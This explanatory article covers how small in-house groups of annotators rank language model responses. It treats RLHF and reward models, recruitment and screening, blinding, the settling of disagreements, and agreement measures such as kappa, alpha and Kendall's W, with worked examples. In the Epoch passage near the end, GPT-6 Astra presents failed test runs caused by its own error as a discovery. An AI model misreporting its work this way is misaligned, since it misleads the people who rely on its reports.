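# Reliability of model-output rankings made by small in-house groups of annotators

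## Why several people rank the same model responses

Developers and researchers use rankings to find out which language model responses people consider better. They collect several responses to one prompt (the question or instruction a user gives a model), either from different models or from repeated runs of the same one. A few annotators, often called "raters" or "labelers" in the literature, each read all the responses and rank them from best to worst. The developers or researchers then combine these rankings into one, often by averaging each response's positions, and treat the result as what people prefer.

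Studies tend to use few annotators. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 computational linguistics conferences in which people judged longer texts written by models. Among the papers that reported the number of annotators, the median was three.

People rank responses because open-ended writing has no answer key. A program can test whether code runs, but nobody has a formula that separates a helpful explanation from a tedious one. Ranking is also practical because, as Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write the good one. Using several annotators helps because any one reader has odd tastes and gets tired, and averaging the rankings partly cancels these effects if they differ from person to person. Averaging does not remove tastes that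 all the annotators share, which is a real worry when they all work in the same office.

### What the rankings are for

The most direct use of these rankings is to compare models or methods. In *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested whether a language model corrects machine translations better when it has the whole document as context. Three professional translators ranked five Korean versions of each of 886 passages, with ties allowed. The corrections made with the whole document had an average rank of 2.22, those made without it 2.39, and the least popular version 4.49. A difference had to be at least 0.19 to be statistically significant, so the rankings clearly identified the worst version but did not show whether having the whole document improved the corrections.

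Developers also use rankings to train models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the best-known account, describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, which takes in a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how much the annotators would like that response. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its responses scored higher.

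*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides RLHF into four steps. Annotators rank responses; developers combine the judgements where more than one person ranked the same responses; they train a reward model on the combined judgements; and they use the reward model to guide the language model's training. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the last two steps and train the language model directly on the preferences. In either case, the annotators see only a tiny fraction of what the model will write, and training extends their judgements to the rest, which can also spread any peculiarity in their rankings.

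More recently, people have begun to rank responses to check an AI judge, a language model that grades the output of other models. *LifeSearch* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems that search the web and write reports. An AI judge marks each report against about 20 requirements. To check whether the judge's scores could be trusted, people ranked anonymised reports from seven of the systems on 30 tasks. The people and the judge put the same four systems on top, in the same order, and differed only over the bottom three.

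This use has grown, though not steadily. Mei and colleagues found that at EMNLP, a large conference, the share of papers in which people and an AI judge assessed the same qualities rose from 4% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, then fell to 12% in 2025. This use also relies heavily on a few people. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators worked through 120 pairs of answers to supply the human reference for six AI judges, after the researchers had excluded a sixth annotator who agreed less with the rest.

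### Ratings, rankings and pairwise choices

Annotators can express a preference in several formats. In a rating, they score one response on a fixed scale, say from 1 to 5, without comparing it to others. In a ranking, they put several responses in order. In a pairwise choice, they pick the better of two responses, and the form may also let them choose a tie or indicate how large the difference is. Lambert gives a typical five-step version, running from "A much better" through "tie" to "B much better".

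Many projects mix the formats. In *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a commercial language model, annotators rated each of two responses from 1 to 5 and then chose between them. In *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, annotators scored every response, compared those with equal scores two at a time, and then wrote out a complete order such as A > C > B = D > E.

Explicit ranking was the rarest format that Mei and colleagues counted. Only 3% of the papers they reviewed used it, while 22% used pairwise choice. Rankings still matter because they are a compact way of collecting pairwise choices, and the two formats share many of the same problems.

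Both formats also omit how much better one response is than another, and whether either is any good. A ranking of four excellent responses looks the same as a ranking of four useless ones. Lambert notes that the chosen answer in training data is only better than the alternatives shown, and that all of the answers may be wrong. This is one reason to collect ratings as well, as OpenAI did when it asked its contractors to score overall quality from 1 to 7.

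### From a ranking to pairs, and from pairs to a reward model

Suppose an annotator ranks four responses in the order A, B, C, D. This ranking implies six pairwise choices: A beats each of the other three, B beats both C and D, and C beats D. In general, a ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairwise choices, because each response forms a pair with K − 1 others and multiplying K by K − 1 counts every pair twice. Nine responses give 36 pairs. The seven systems in *LifeSearch* give 21, and the people and the AI judge ordered 19 of them the same way.

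Converting one person's ranking of nine responses into pairs yields 36 comparisons, but these are not 36 independent pieces of evidence. Someone who places A above B and B above C has also placed A above C. Four responses form six pairs, and judging each pair separately could produce 64 different sets of choices (leaving ties aside). Only 24 of these match a ranking. The other 40 contain a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which a ranking cannot contain. The comparisons also all come from one person reading the responses on one occasion, so if that person misread the prompt, the error may affect every comparison.

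Ouyang and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they shuffled all the pairs into one large dataset. The reward model overfitted after a single pass, fitting those particular examples at the expense of new ones. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together as a single training example.

The reward model itself rests on a simple assumption about how scores relate to choices. Write r(A) for the score of response A. The model takes the probability that an annotator prefers A to B to be

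P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

When two responses have equal scores, the model assigns each a probability of one half of being preferred. A response that leads by 1 point has a probability of about 73%, and one that leads by 2 points has about 88%. For each pair, the training procedure computes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the annotator's choice. It averages these values over the K(K − 1)/2 pairs from a prompt with K responses and adjusts the model to reduce the average. Without the averaging, a prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as a prompt with four.

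The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the result. A score of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself, and OpenAI had to set the zero point by convention. Like the rankings it is trained on, the reward model can indicate which response annotators would favour, but not whether that response is good enough.

### Who the annotators are

An in-house group is a small set of annotators whom the developer knows: staff, a paper's own authors, students, or contractors the developer manages directly. Typical examples are the five students who judged the output in *A Universal Avoidance Method for Diverse Multi-branch Generation* (2026) and the three software engineers and three computer science researchers in *PADMÉ* (2026), who worked in two separate groups of three. In a survey by Mei and colleagues, 31% of the papers that described their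 annotators recruited students, and 13% used their own authors.

A crowd platform is an open marketplace where large numbers of people do short tasks for pay. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025) used 428 annotators from one such platform, Prolific, but only three of them judged any given item. A crowd study can therefore involve hundreds of people and still decide each comparison with no more votes than an in-house group would cast. The advantage of a crowd is that the judges change from item to item, so no one person's taste affects the whole dataset.

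A hired expert pool falls between the two. An outside company recruits people with professional credentials and supplies them to the developer. Of the 51 lawyers who judged legal texts for *JudgmentBench* (2026), 40 came through the data company Snorkel AI. Mercor, another such company, says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026).

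The line between an in-house group and a crowd is not sharp. OpenAI found its roughly 40 InstructGPT contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, but it also screened them, trained them and answered their questions in a shared chat room, which makes them closer to an in-house group. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that, as a result, their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values.

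### Agreement, other groups, and quality

The trustworthiness of a small group's ranking depends on whether the annotators agree with each other, whether another group would reach the same result, and whether the result measures quality. Agreement can be checked without new data, but it does not establish the other two.

*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) shows how badly this assumption can fail. Narayanan had an AI judge rate 1,600 news summaries from an older dataset, in which three experts and five crowdworkers had each rated every summary from 1 to 5. The AI judge's scores correlated at 0.55 with the experts' average and at 0.04 with the crowdworkers' average, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

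One crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were responding to something in common rather than clicking at random. The experts' average predicted the crowdworkers' average no better than the AI judge did, so the problem was not with the judge. The crowdworkers' ratings depended partly on which news article a summary came from and showed no detectable relation to which system had written it, so their average was not useful for comparing the systems, even though it was consistent.

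The two groups in this dataset differed in procedure as well as membership. The experts rated in two rounds and saw each other's first scores before the second. Narayanan does not identify the cause of the gap or claim that the experts were right. Even so, agreement within one group is very weak evidence of what a different group would decide.

In a less extreme case, *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared the judgements of a well-known benchmark's creators with those of experts they had recruited, using 246 comparisons on which neither group was internally split. The two groups picked opposite winners in 8.5% of the comparisons, but their judgements ranked the six models in exactly the same order. A second group may therefore confirm an in-house ranking of models while contradicting some of the verdicts on individual responses. Those contradictions don't matter to someone who only needs the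 model ranking.

Quality is the hardest of the three to establish, because even universal agreement would not prove it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early experiment in this kind of training, warned that testing a model on the same pool of annotators who supplied its training data is "perilous", since success shows that the model has fitted those people, not that their judgements capture what the developers care about.

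What counts as quality also depends on the annotators' role. Coyne distinguishes three roles, in which annotators stand in for the system's designers, supply evidence about some fact, or hold authority as representatives of the public. If they stand in for the designers, close agreement is a good sign, and the designers may overrule any ranking they dislike. If they supply evidence of what a population prefers, their disagreement may be what needs recording. Three colleagues can plausibly stand in for the designers, but it is much harder to see how they could speak for the public, since Coyne's argument for authority requires a random or representative selection.

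### Three annotators and four responses

A small invented case makes these questions concrete. Three colleagues rank four responses, A, B, C and D, to the same prompt.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | A | B | C | D |
| Annotator 2 | A | B | C | D |
| Annotator 3 | B | C | D | A |

All three annotators prefer B to C and C to D, and they disagree only about where A belongs. Different explanations could produce the same table. Annotator 3 may have unusual taste, in which case another three colleagues might well all put A first. Or A may be the most fluent of the four responses but cite a court case that does not exist, and annotator 3 may have been the only one who looked it up.

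The developer still has to pick the best response, and the three annotators' rankings don't make the choice clear. Two put A first, but the third put it last, and nobody put B lower than second.

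## How in-house ranking rounds are organised

Asking annotator 3 why A came last will tell the developer little if the three colleagues understood the task differently. If nobody told them to check citations and annotator 3 checked anyway, the disagreement comes from a gap in the instructions, and clearer instructions might remove it. Most steps in a well-run round are meant to rule out such explanations, so that the remaining disagreements are about the responses.

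### OpenAI's early rounds with contractors

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives an early and unusually detailed account of such a round. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, using contractors' choices between pairs of summaries. In OpenAI's 2019 experiment, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the annotators had liked summaries that the researchers thought poor, and the model had learned to write more of them. To avoid repeating this, the researchers first compared many summaries themselves. They then hired a few annotators and talked through the disagreements before writing instructions for a larger group.

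OpenAI gave new contractors paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some pairs, it immediately showed them which summary the researchers had chosen and why. It kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. In the main round, annotators first read each summary without the original post and wrote down what they took it to mean. This exposed vagueness that they would not have noticed if they had already read the post. They then marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how sure they were.

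Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement on the pairs of summaries that researchers had judged most often, excluding cases where someone had no preference. Contractors chose the same summary as a researcher 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). Chance agreement would be 50%. Contractors matched the researchers about as well as the researchers matched one another, which suggests that much of the remaining disagreement came from the difficulty of the choices rather than careless work. OpenAI had kept only contractors who tended to agree with it, so the 77% doesn't apply to ordinary readers.

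For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used a longer screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked several responses to the same prompt, wrote their own answers to delicate prompts, and said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The researchers set soft cut-offs of 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. In the main task, a contractor scored each response by itself and answered questions about specific faults, then ranked all four to nine responses. The instructions encouraged ties between responses of similar quality.

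The screened contractors who supplied the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, which OpenAI hired through the same companies without the screening test, reached 77.3%. These figures give no sign that screening made annotators more consistent, though Ouyang and colleagues did not design the comparison to test this. They also wanted annotators who would notice sensitive content, which agreement rates don't measure.

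### Recruiting colleagues and volunteers

Groups of colleagues rarely take a test like OpenAI's. For *USR*, a study of automatic ways to score chatbot replies, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) used six dialogue researchers instead of a crowd platform. They did so because the instructions were long and they wanted to hold a group discussion after a trial run. They also wanted to study how individual annotators differed, which required many judgements from each person and would be impossible with a crowd in which each person judges only a few items.

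Li and Shen (2026) ran one of the more informal rounds. For *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, they recruited two unpaid volunteers from their own research institution. The volunteers scored a small language model's responses, which helped with a request, refused it or asked for more information under a stated policy. Li and Shen recorded no qualifications and argued that the task required none, because each item included the full policy. That argument holds only if accuracy is defined narrowly. The volunteers' "factuality" score covered whether a response fitted the information in front of them and avoided obviously unsupported claims. Volunteers using that definition could easily miss the invented court case in response A.

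Screening removes annotators who are careless or lack the necessary knowledge. If the test measures agreement with the organisers, it also removes careful, knowledgeable people with different preferences. This is fine if the developer wants to apply the organisers' standard at scale, but not if the aim is to find out what other people like.

### Writing the criteria and trying them out

Annotators need to know what "better" means, and especially which quality takes priority when two conflict. If the instructions leave this open, each annotator will decide privately. When OpenAI's contractors ranked InstructGPT responses for training, their instructions put helpfulness to the user first, but for the final evaluations the instructions put truthfulness and harmlessness first. An annotator could reasonably rank a fluent legal answer with a fake citation near the top under the training instructions,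 but should rank it near the bottom under the evaluation instructions.

Mehri and Eskenazi defined individual qualities in detail. They gave annotators a fairly rigid definition of "interesting" to replace personal taste, because a person who dislikes football may find every remark about it dull. They then ran a pilot in which each of the six researchers scored 30 replies from five conversations. The group calculated agreement on every question, met to discuss the results, and revised the instructions. One change gave annotators three options instead of two for judging whether a reply fitted the conversation. After these revisions, they began the full round of 660 replies, with three people scoring each one.

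A pilot takes a few hours and can keep an ambiguous question from spoiling a whole round, but it can't remove every source of disagreement. In the full round, the average correlation between two annotators' scores for overall quality was 0.72 on one set of conversations and 0.66 on the other. For whether a reply was understandable, the correlations were only 0.51 and 0.30. Mehri and Eskenazi attribute the lowest figure to differences in background knowledge. Nearly all the replies in that set were understandable, and the exceptions depended on knowing, for instance, that "cod" can mean the video game Call of Duty. The annotators also weighed the same qualities differently in their overall scores. One cared most about whether a reply sounded natural, while another paid more attention to whether it used the supplied fact.

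Developers often split quality into narrow criteria in the hope that people will agree more, but the evidence for this is mixed. *EditScore* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had experts independently rank images that AI models had edited on request. By its strictest measure, the experts agreed 90% of the time on how well the edits followed the instruction, but only 79% of the time on overall quality. In contrast, the dialogue researchers agreed more about overall quality than about any specific quality on their first set of conversations. The two studies measured agreement differently, and the chatbot replies ranged from incoherent to very good, which makes overall quality easier to agree on.

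Detailed criteria also favour whoever knows them. In the dialogue study, newly written human replies averaged 4.80 out of 5 for overall quality on the first set of conversations, while the original human replies averaged 4.25. Mehri and Eskenazi suggest that the writers of the new replies may have had the scoring in mind. A model could gain the same advantage if its developers tuned it to the checklist their colleagues later use to judge it.

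Li and Shen gave their two volunteers a 36-item pilot, followed by a discussion of the scoring guide, and left the pilot scores out of their results. Organisers should routinely exclude pilot scores, because the annotators have discussed those items and may have judged them under instructions that later changed. A drawback of discussion is that a group can settle on private rules that outsiders wouldn't follow.

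### Judging alone, without names, in a shuffled order

After the pilot, annotators should work separately. If one hears that a colleague loved response B, the developer learns little from the second judgement beyond what the first already showed.

Hiding the models' names matters more in-house than on a crowd platform, because the annotators may have built one of the models. In the main round, Li and Shen hid the model's identity, an AI judge's scores, the action the policy required, and the other volunteer's scores, since each could have pulled a volunteer's score towards the answer they thought was expected. Removing names doesn't always hide a model, because someone who uses it every day may recognise its phrasing or frequent bullet points. Organisers can test for this by asking annotators at the end to guess which model wrote each answer.

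Shuffling the responses protects against the effects of position. An annotator may read the first response closely and skim the last, or judge the rest against the first. If model A's response always appears first, any advantage of that position looks like an advantage of model A. If each annotator sees a fresh random order for each prompt, every model benefits about equally over many prompts. The advantage may not cancel out on a single prompt with three annotators, so shuffling protects a comparison of models much better than a ranking of the responses to one prompt.

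The organisers can bias the result by choosing which outputs to show, because the same model can produce a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next. Li and Shen had five responses for every combination of situation and action, and chose the one the volunteers saw using a fixed formula that did not depend on the scores. Luo and colleagues drew the five images for each ranking at random from a larger pool. Both methods prevent researchers from selecting the best outputs of a model they favour.

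### Overlap and check items

Measuring agreement requires several people to judge some of the same items. Projects differ widely in how much overlap they include.

| Project | Annotators | What they judged | Separate judgements per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Contractors | Pairs of summaries | Usually one; 10–20% of each person's items came from a shared pool |
| Ouyang and colleagues | About 40 contractors | Four to nine responses | Usually one |
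| Mehri and Eskenazi | Six dialogue researchers | Single chatbot replies | Three |
| Luo and colleagues | Experts in generative AI | Five edited images | One, reached jointly by two people |
| Li and Shen | Two volunteers | Single responses | Two |

Overlap also corrects individual mistakes. On pairs that enough contractors had judged, Stiennon and colleagues found that the most common answer among three contractors matched the researchers' answer 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single contractor. They still collected only one answer for most pairs, because they preferred to spend the money on judging more pairs for training. A developer choosing between a handful of responses has much less reason to collect only one answer per pair.

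The shared items should be a random sample. If organisers ask for a second opinion only on cases that look hard, agreement on those cases will understate agreement across the whole round. Varying who works with whom also helps. Mehri and Eskenazi assigned annotators to conversations at random, so that each person's scores could overlap with those of several colleagues. If the same three people had always worked together, a difference between the two trios would have stayed hidden.

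Check items are ones the organisers already have an answer for. They can show whether an annotator is paying attention if one response has an obvious fault, such as breaking off mid-sentence or answering another question. A close call between two decent responses can't show this, because an attentive annotator may disagree with the organisers for good reasons. Removing people over close calls raises agreement almost automatically, so the exclusion of the sixth annotator in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* should be treated with caution. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out the contractors with the lowest agreement did not improve their reward model. It is safer to use check items to test attention, and to write down the rule for excluding someone before the round begins.

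### Settling disagreements

Once the separate judgements are in, organisers can average them, ask a further person to decide, or have the annotators talk. Li and Shen combined averaging with discussion. Their volunteers scored 528 responses from 0 to 3 on five qualities, and a formula turned the scores into a loss between 0 and 1, where lower is better:

loss = 1 − (0.30 × safety + 0.30 × policy adherence + 0.15 × usefulness + 0.10 × factuality + 0.15 × overall quality) / 3.

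Under rules fixed in advance, the volunteers discussed a response if their scores for safety or policy adherence differed by at least 2 points, if they disagreed about whether the response was acceptable or which action was right, or if their losses differed by more than 0.25. They resolved 100 responses together this way. For the other 428, Li and Shen averaged the two losses.

Two volunteers' scores can differ by a sizeable amount without triggering a discussion. Suppose one volunteer scores a response 1 point lower than the other on safety, policy adherence and usefulness. The losses then differ by (0.30 + 0.30 + 0.15) / 3 = 0.25, just short of the trigger. This does little harm if the stricter volunteer is equally strict about every response, because all the responses move by the same amount and their order stays the same. But if the volunteer is strict only about refusals, for example,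 the average pushes refusals down the ranking.

Rules of this sort also can't catch an error that both people make. If neither volunteer notices a false statement, their scores match and nobody looks at the response again. A third person reviewing a random sample of the responses with matching scores would find some of these errors.

Li and Shen kept the original scores so they could check how much their main result depended on the discussions. They were measuring how much worse a controller does when it sees only the policy and two on/off features from inside the language model than when it has full information. In one analysis of 80 situations, this gap was 0.026 using the first volunteer's scores, 0.054 using the second's, 0.032 using the plain average of the two, and 0.035 using the version with discussed items. The gap was above zero in every version, so the conclusion that information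 was missing didn't depend on either volunteer. However, the size of the gap differed by a factor of two between the volunteers, and by much less between discussing and averaging.

Luo and colleagues had two experts rank the five images entirely by discussion, placing images of similar quality in the same tier. With tiers, the experts didn't have to invent an order between images they couldn't tell apart. In the study's notation, 3|12|45 means that image 3 is best, images 1 and 2 are tied below it, and images 4 and 5 are tied at the bottom. This ranking supplies eight of the ten possible pairs, because the researchers discarded the two ties.

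To test the method, Luo and colleagues compared four experts working alone with four pairs working together on the same images. Strict agreement on whether an edit had left the rest of the image intact was 83% between single experts and 95% between pairs. For overall quality, it was 79% and 90%. Their explanation is that one person can easily miss small distortions in the background, which a partner may point out. This is plausible, but the experiment did not include pairs of experts who ranked separately and then had their rankings averaged, so it can't show whether discussion helped or whether adding a second person would have been enough.

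The researchers also report that a single pair matched the majority of the expert pool more than 97% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because single experts already matched the majority between 95% and 98% of the time, depending on the criterion, and the majority included the votes of the people being compared with it. Based on this check, the researchers had only one pair rank each set of images in the final benchmark. Without a second, separate ranking of those images, other researchers can't calculate how reliable the published rankings are.

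### Why agreement comes before discussion

Suppose two annotators make 100 pairwise choices, agree on 75, and settle the other 25 through discussion. Their final answers agree on all 100, whether the discussion uncovered real errors or the more senior person won every argument. Only the initial agreement rate of 75% is evidence of how two other people might judge the same pairs.

Discussing comparisons can greatly increase agreement. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI report that researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 80% on the easiest, but about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. Publishing only the last figure would hide how difficult and partly subjective the task is.

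The safest procedure is to save every annotator's judgements before any discussion and calculate agreement from those. Li and Shen did this by locking both volunteers' scores before applying the rules for discussion and storing the resolved scores separately. The 428 responses that were not discussed do not amount to 81% agreement, since many may have received different scores within the permitted range.

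Agreement between pairs of annotators is a legitimate measure if they conferred only with their partners, because no pair influenced another. It shows how reproducible a pair's joint decision is, so it isn't equivalent to agreement between individuals. The final agreement among the experts in Narayanan's news-summary dataset is a less clear case, because it partly reflects their having seen each other's first scores.

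### One expert or several annotators

Some teams may prefer to let one expert decide instead of having a group rank the outputs. The case for this is strongest when the developer wants to apply a particular standard and the expert sets it. If the head of a legal team decides which drafts may go to clients, three colleagues asked to rank the drafts would be guessing at that person's opinion. A single expert is also quick, applies one view of the trade-offs, and can explain a surprising verdict. In Coyne's terms, the expert stands in for the system's designers, so a colleague's different taste doesn't matter.

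When a team appoints a single expert, nobody can tell the expert's standard from the expert's mistakes. OpenAI's researchers knew what their project was for, and two of them still chose different summaries about a quarter of the time. In the image study, three of the four experts who worked alone matched the majority on overall quality about 97% of the time, while the fourth matched it 89% of the time. A team with only one expert cannot know whether it has picked someone like the fourth.

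The research group Epoch AI grades models on its own work. In October 2026, it gave six models one attempt at each of 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each score was the share of Epoch's requirements for an employee that the work met. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, but Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that work at this level would still go back for revision. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

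Epoch has a good reason to rely on its own staff, because an employer is entitled to set its own standard. In their newsletter, Mantell and Stewart name Kelly Hong and Greg Burnham as the researchers who ran the October tests. Neither the newsletter nor the summary by Hong and colleagues identifies the graders or gives their rate of agreement.

How much this matters depends on the requirement. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of its test runs returned no answer, and it then presented the failures as a discovery about the models it was testing. Any competent researcher would mark that as an error. In another task, Fable 5.1 drew a chart that Epoch considered too cluttered for its house style, but two designers might well disagree about whether it was too cluttered.

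A team with a single decision-maker can still estimate how much its rankings depend on that person. A second expert ranks a random sample of the same responses without seeing the first expert's verdicts, and the team calculates how often the two agree before they discuss them. The first expert's decisions still stand. If the two often disagree, the team should be cautious about acting on small differences between responses and should check whether the written criteria left something out.

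## How agreement is measured, and how reliable an average is

Suppose two experts compare 100 pairs of responses and pick the same winner in 73 of them. Their percentage agreement is 73%, about the same as OpenAI's researchers and InstructGPT contractors achieved. Two people tossing coins would agree on about 50 pairs, so the experts exceeded chance by about 23 pairs out of a possible 50.

### Agreement beyond chance

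Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, turns this reasoning into a formula for two annotators:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. To find chance agreement, multiply the two annotators' rates of using each label and add up the results. If each expert picks the left-hand response half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. For balanced two-way choices with observed agreement p, the formula therefore reduces to

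kappa = (p − 0.5) / 0.5 = 2p − 1,

and 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.46.

If the form adds a tie option and both annotators choose "left", "right" and "tie" equally often, chance agreement drops to one third, and 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.60. Agreement percentages from forms with and without a tie option are therefore not directly comparable.

Percentages can mislead even when everyone uses the same form. For *BLUEPRINT Rebuilding a Legacy* (2026), a study of search tools for engineering documents, three people graded documents for relevance on a scale from 0 to 2. One pair of annotators agreed on 76.7% of documents, with a kappa of 0.51. Another pair agreed slightly more often, on 77.2%, but had a kappa of only 0.36. The kappa formula implies that chance agreement was about 52% for the first pair and 64% for the second. Chance agreement rises when both annotators give most documents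 the same grade.

### When almost every answer is the same

In extreme cases, kappa can be close to zero even when the annotators almost always agree. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, gives an example in which two people decide whether each of 125 participants has a trait. Both answer yes for 118 participants, and they disagree about the other seven. They agree 94.4% of the time, yet kappa is about −0.02, because two people who answered yes this often at random would agree 94.5% of the time.

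Gwet's alternative, AC1, keeps the form of kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. Gwet assumes that annotators guess only some of the time, and that an even split between yes and no suggests more guessing. If q is the overall share of yes answers, chance agreement is 2q(1 − q). In the example this is only 0.05, so AC1 is 0.94. When yes and no are equally common, chance agreement is 0.5 and AC1 equals 2p − 1, as kappa does. However, two annotators who clicked "yes" on nearly everything without reading would also get a high AC1.

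When annotators give preferences, how evenly their answers split between the two labels depends on how the organisers label the responses. Suppose two annotators compare a new model with an old one on 100 prompts. Each prefers the new model 90 times, and they agree on 84 prompts. If the labels are "new" and "old", chance agreement is 0.82 and kappa is 0.11. If the organisers randomly label the two responses X and Y for each prompt, each annotator picks X about half the time, so chance agreement is about 0.5 and the same judgements give a kappa of about 0.68.

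Both figures are correct. The 0.68 means the annotators agree on winners far more often than they would by picking winners at random, and the 0.11 means they barely agree on which few prompts the old model handled better. A developer choosing between the models needs the first kind of agreement, while someone collecting examples of the new model's failures needs the second. If a report labels its figure only "kappa", readers can't tell which kind it measures.

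### Several annotators and missing judgements

Cohen's kappa requires the same two people to judge every item. In-house rounds often have three or more annotators, some of whom miss a few items. Krippendorff's alpha can handle this. It compares disagreements instead of agreements:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance.

In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, Krippendorff (2011) works through an example with four observers, 12 items and values from 1 to 5, where 7 of the 48 possible judgements are missing. An item that only one observer judged is excluded, since it can't show agreement or disagreement. The other items count even if some of their judgements are missing.

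Alpha can also give near misses less weight than large differences. In this example, for the same judgements, it is 0.74 if the values are treated as unordered categories, 0.82 if they are treated as ordered ranks, and 0.85 if they are treated as numbers with equal steps between them. Alpha is higher when order counts because most of the disagreements are between neighbouring values. Researchers who report alpha should therefore say which version they used.

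Alpha and Cohen's kappa give close but not identical values when two annotators label every item with unordered categories, though *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing agreement measures, describes them as equivalent in this case. In another of Krippendorff's examples, two people agree on six of ten yes-or-no items, which gives an alpha of 0.095 and a kappa of 0.091. The difference, which is rarely large enough to matter, arises because kappa uses each person's own rate of answering yes, while alpha pools the two rates and adjusts for the small number of items.

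James also recommends publishing a confidence interval with any of these measures, and warns that verbal grades such as "moderate" or "substantial" agreement depend on thresholds that not all researchers accept. An interval is especially useful for an in-house round, where agreement may be calculated from only a few dozen shared items.

### Comparing whole rankings

Kappa treats answers as labels, so it would count two complete rankings as simply the same or different. Rank correlations measure how different they are. They run from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for exactly opposite ones. The three colleagues from the invented example gave these positions to the four responses:

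| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Annotator 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Annotator 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Rank sum | 6 | 5 | 8 | 11 |

Spearman's rho uses the difference d between the positions that two annotators give each response. For n responses without ties,

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)).

Annotators 1 and 3 differ by three places on A and by one place on each of the others. The squared differences add up to 12, so rho is 1 − 72/60 = −0.2. Annotators 1 and 2 gave the same ranking, so their rho is 1, and the rho for annotators 2 and 3 is also −0.2. The average over the three pairs is (1 − 0.2 − 0.2) / 3 = 0.2.

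Kendall's tau instead takes the number of response pairs that two annotators put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Annotators 1 and 3 agree on three pairs and disagree on three, so their tau is 0. Tau is higher than rho here because rho squares the differences, so A's fall from first to last counts more. Without ties, tau equals 2p − 1, where p is the share of pairs on which the two annotators agree. Across all three pairs of annotators, 12 of the 18 comparisons match, so pairwise agreement is 67% and the average tau is 0.33.

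Kendall's W summarises all the rankings at once by measuring how far apart the rank sums are. In the example, their mean is 7.5, and the squared distances from it add up to S = 21. If all three annotators had given the same ranking, the rank sums would have been 3, 6, 9 and 12, and S would have been 45. W is the ratio of the two, 21/45 = 0.47. For m annotators and n responses, the general formula is

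W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)).

W is easy to misread because 0 is not the value that chance produces. Legendre (2005), in *Species Associations*, gives the relationship between W and the average rho, which can be rearranged as

average rho = (mW − 1) / (m − 1).

For the three colleagues, this is (3 × 0.47 − 1) / 2 = 0.2, as before. When people rank at random, the expected average rho is 0, so the expected W is 1/m, which is 0.33 for three annotators and 0.5 for two. A W of 0.47 from three people therefore shows much weaker agreement than it seems to, and from two people it would show slightly less agreement than expected from random ranking.

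### Why one prompt is not enough

Three people ranking four responses at random would reach a W of 0.47 or more about 30% of the time, so the colleagues' result on this one prompt is not evidence that they share a standard.

With three random rankings of four responses, the average rho on a single prompt typically differs from zero by about 0.33 (its standard deviation). Averaged over 100 prompts, it typically differs by only 0.03. An average rho of 0.2 over 100 prompts would therefore be very unlikely to come from random rankings, even though it still means weak agreement. So researchers should always estimate reliability from many prompts rather than one.

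Agreement is best measured by calculating the correlation within each prompt and then averaging over prompts. If annotators rate responses and the organisers correlate all the ratings together, the annotators may seem to agree only because some prompts produce better responses than others. This partly explains why Narayanan's crowdworkers were consistent. Correlating rankings within each prompt avoids the problem because every prompt has a first and last place, however good its responses are.

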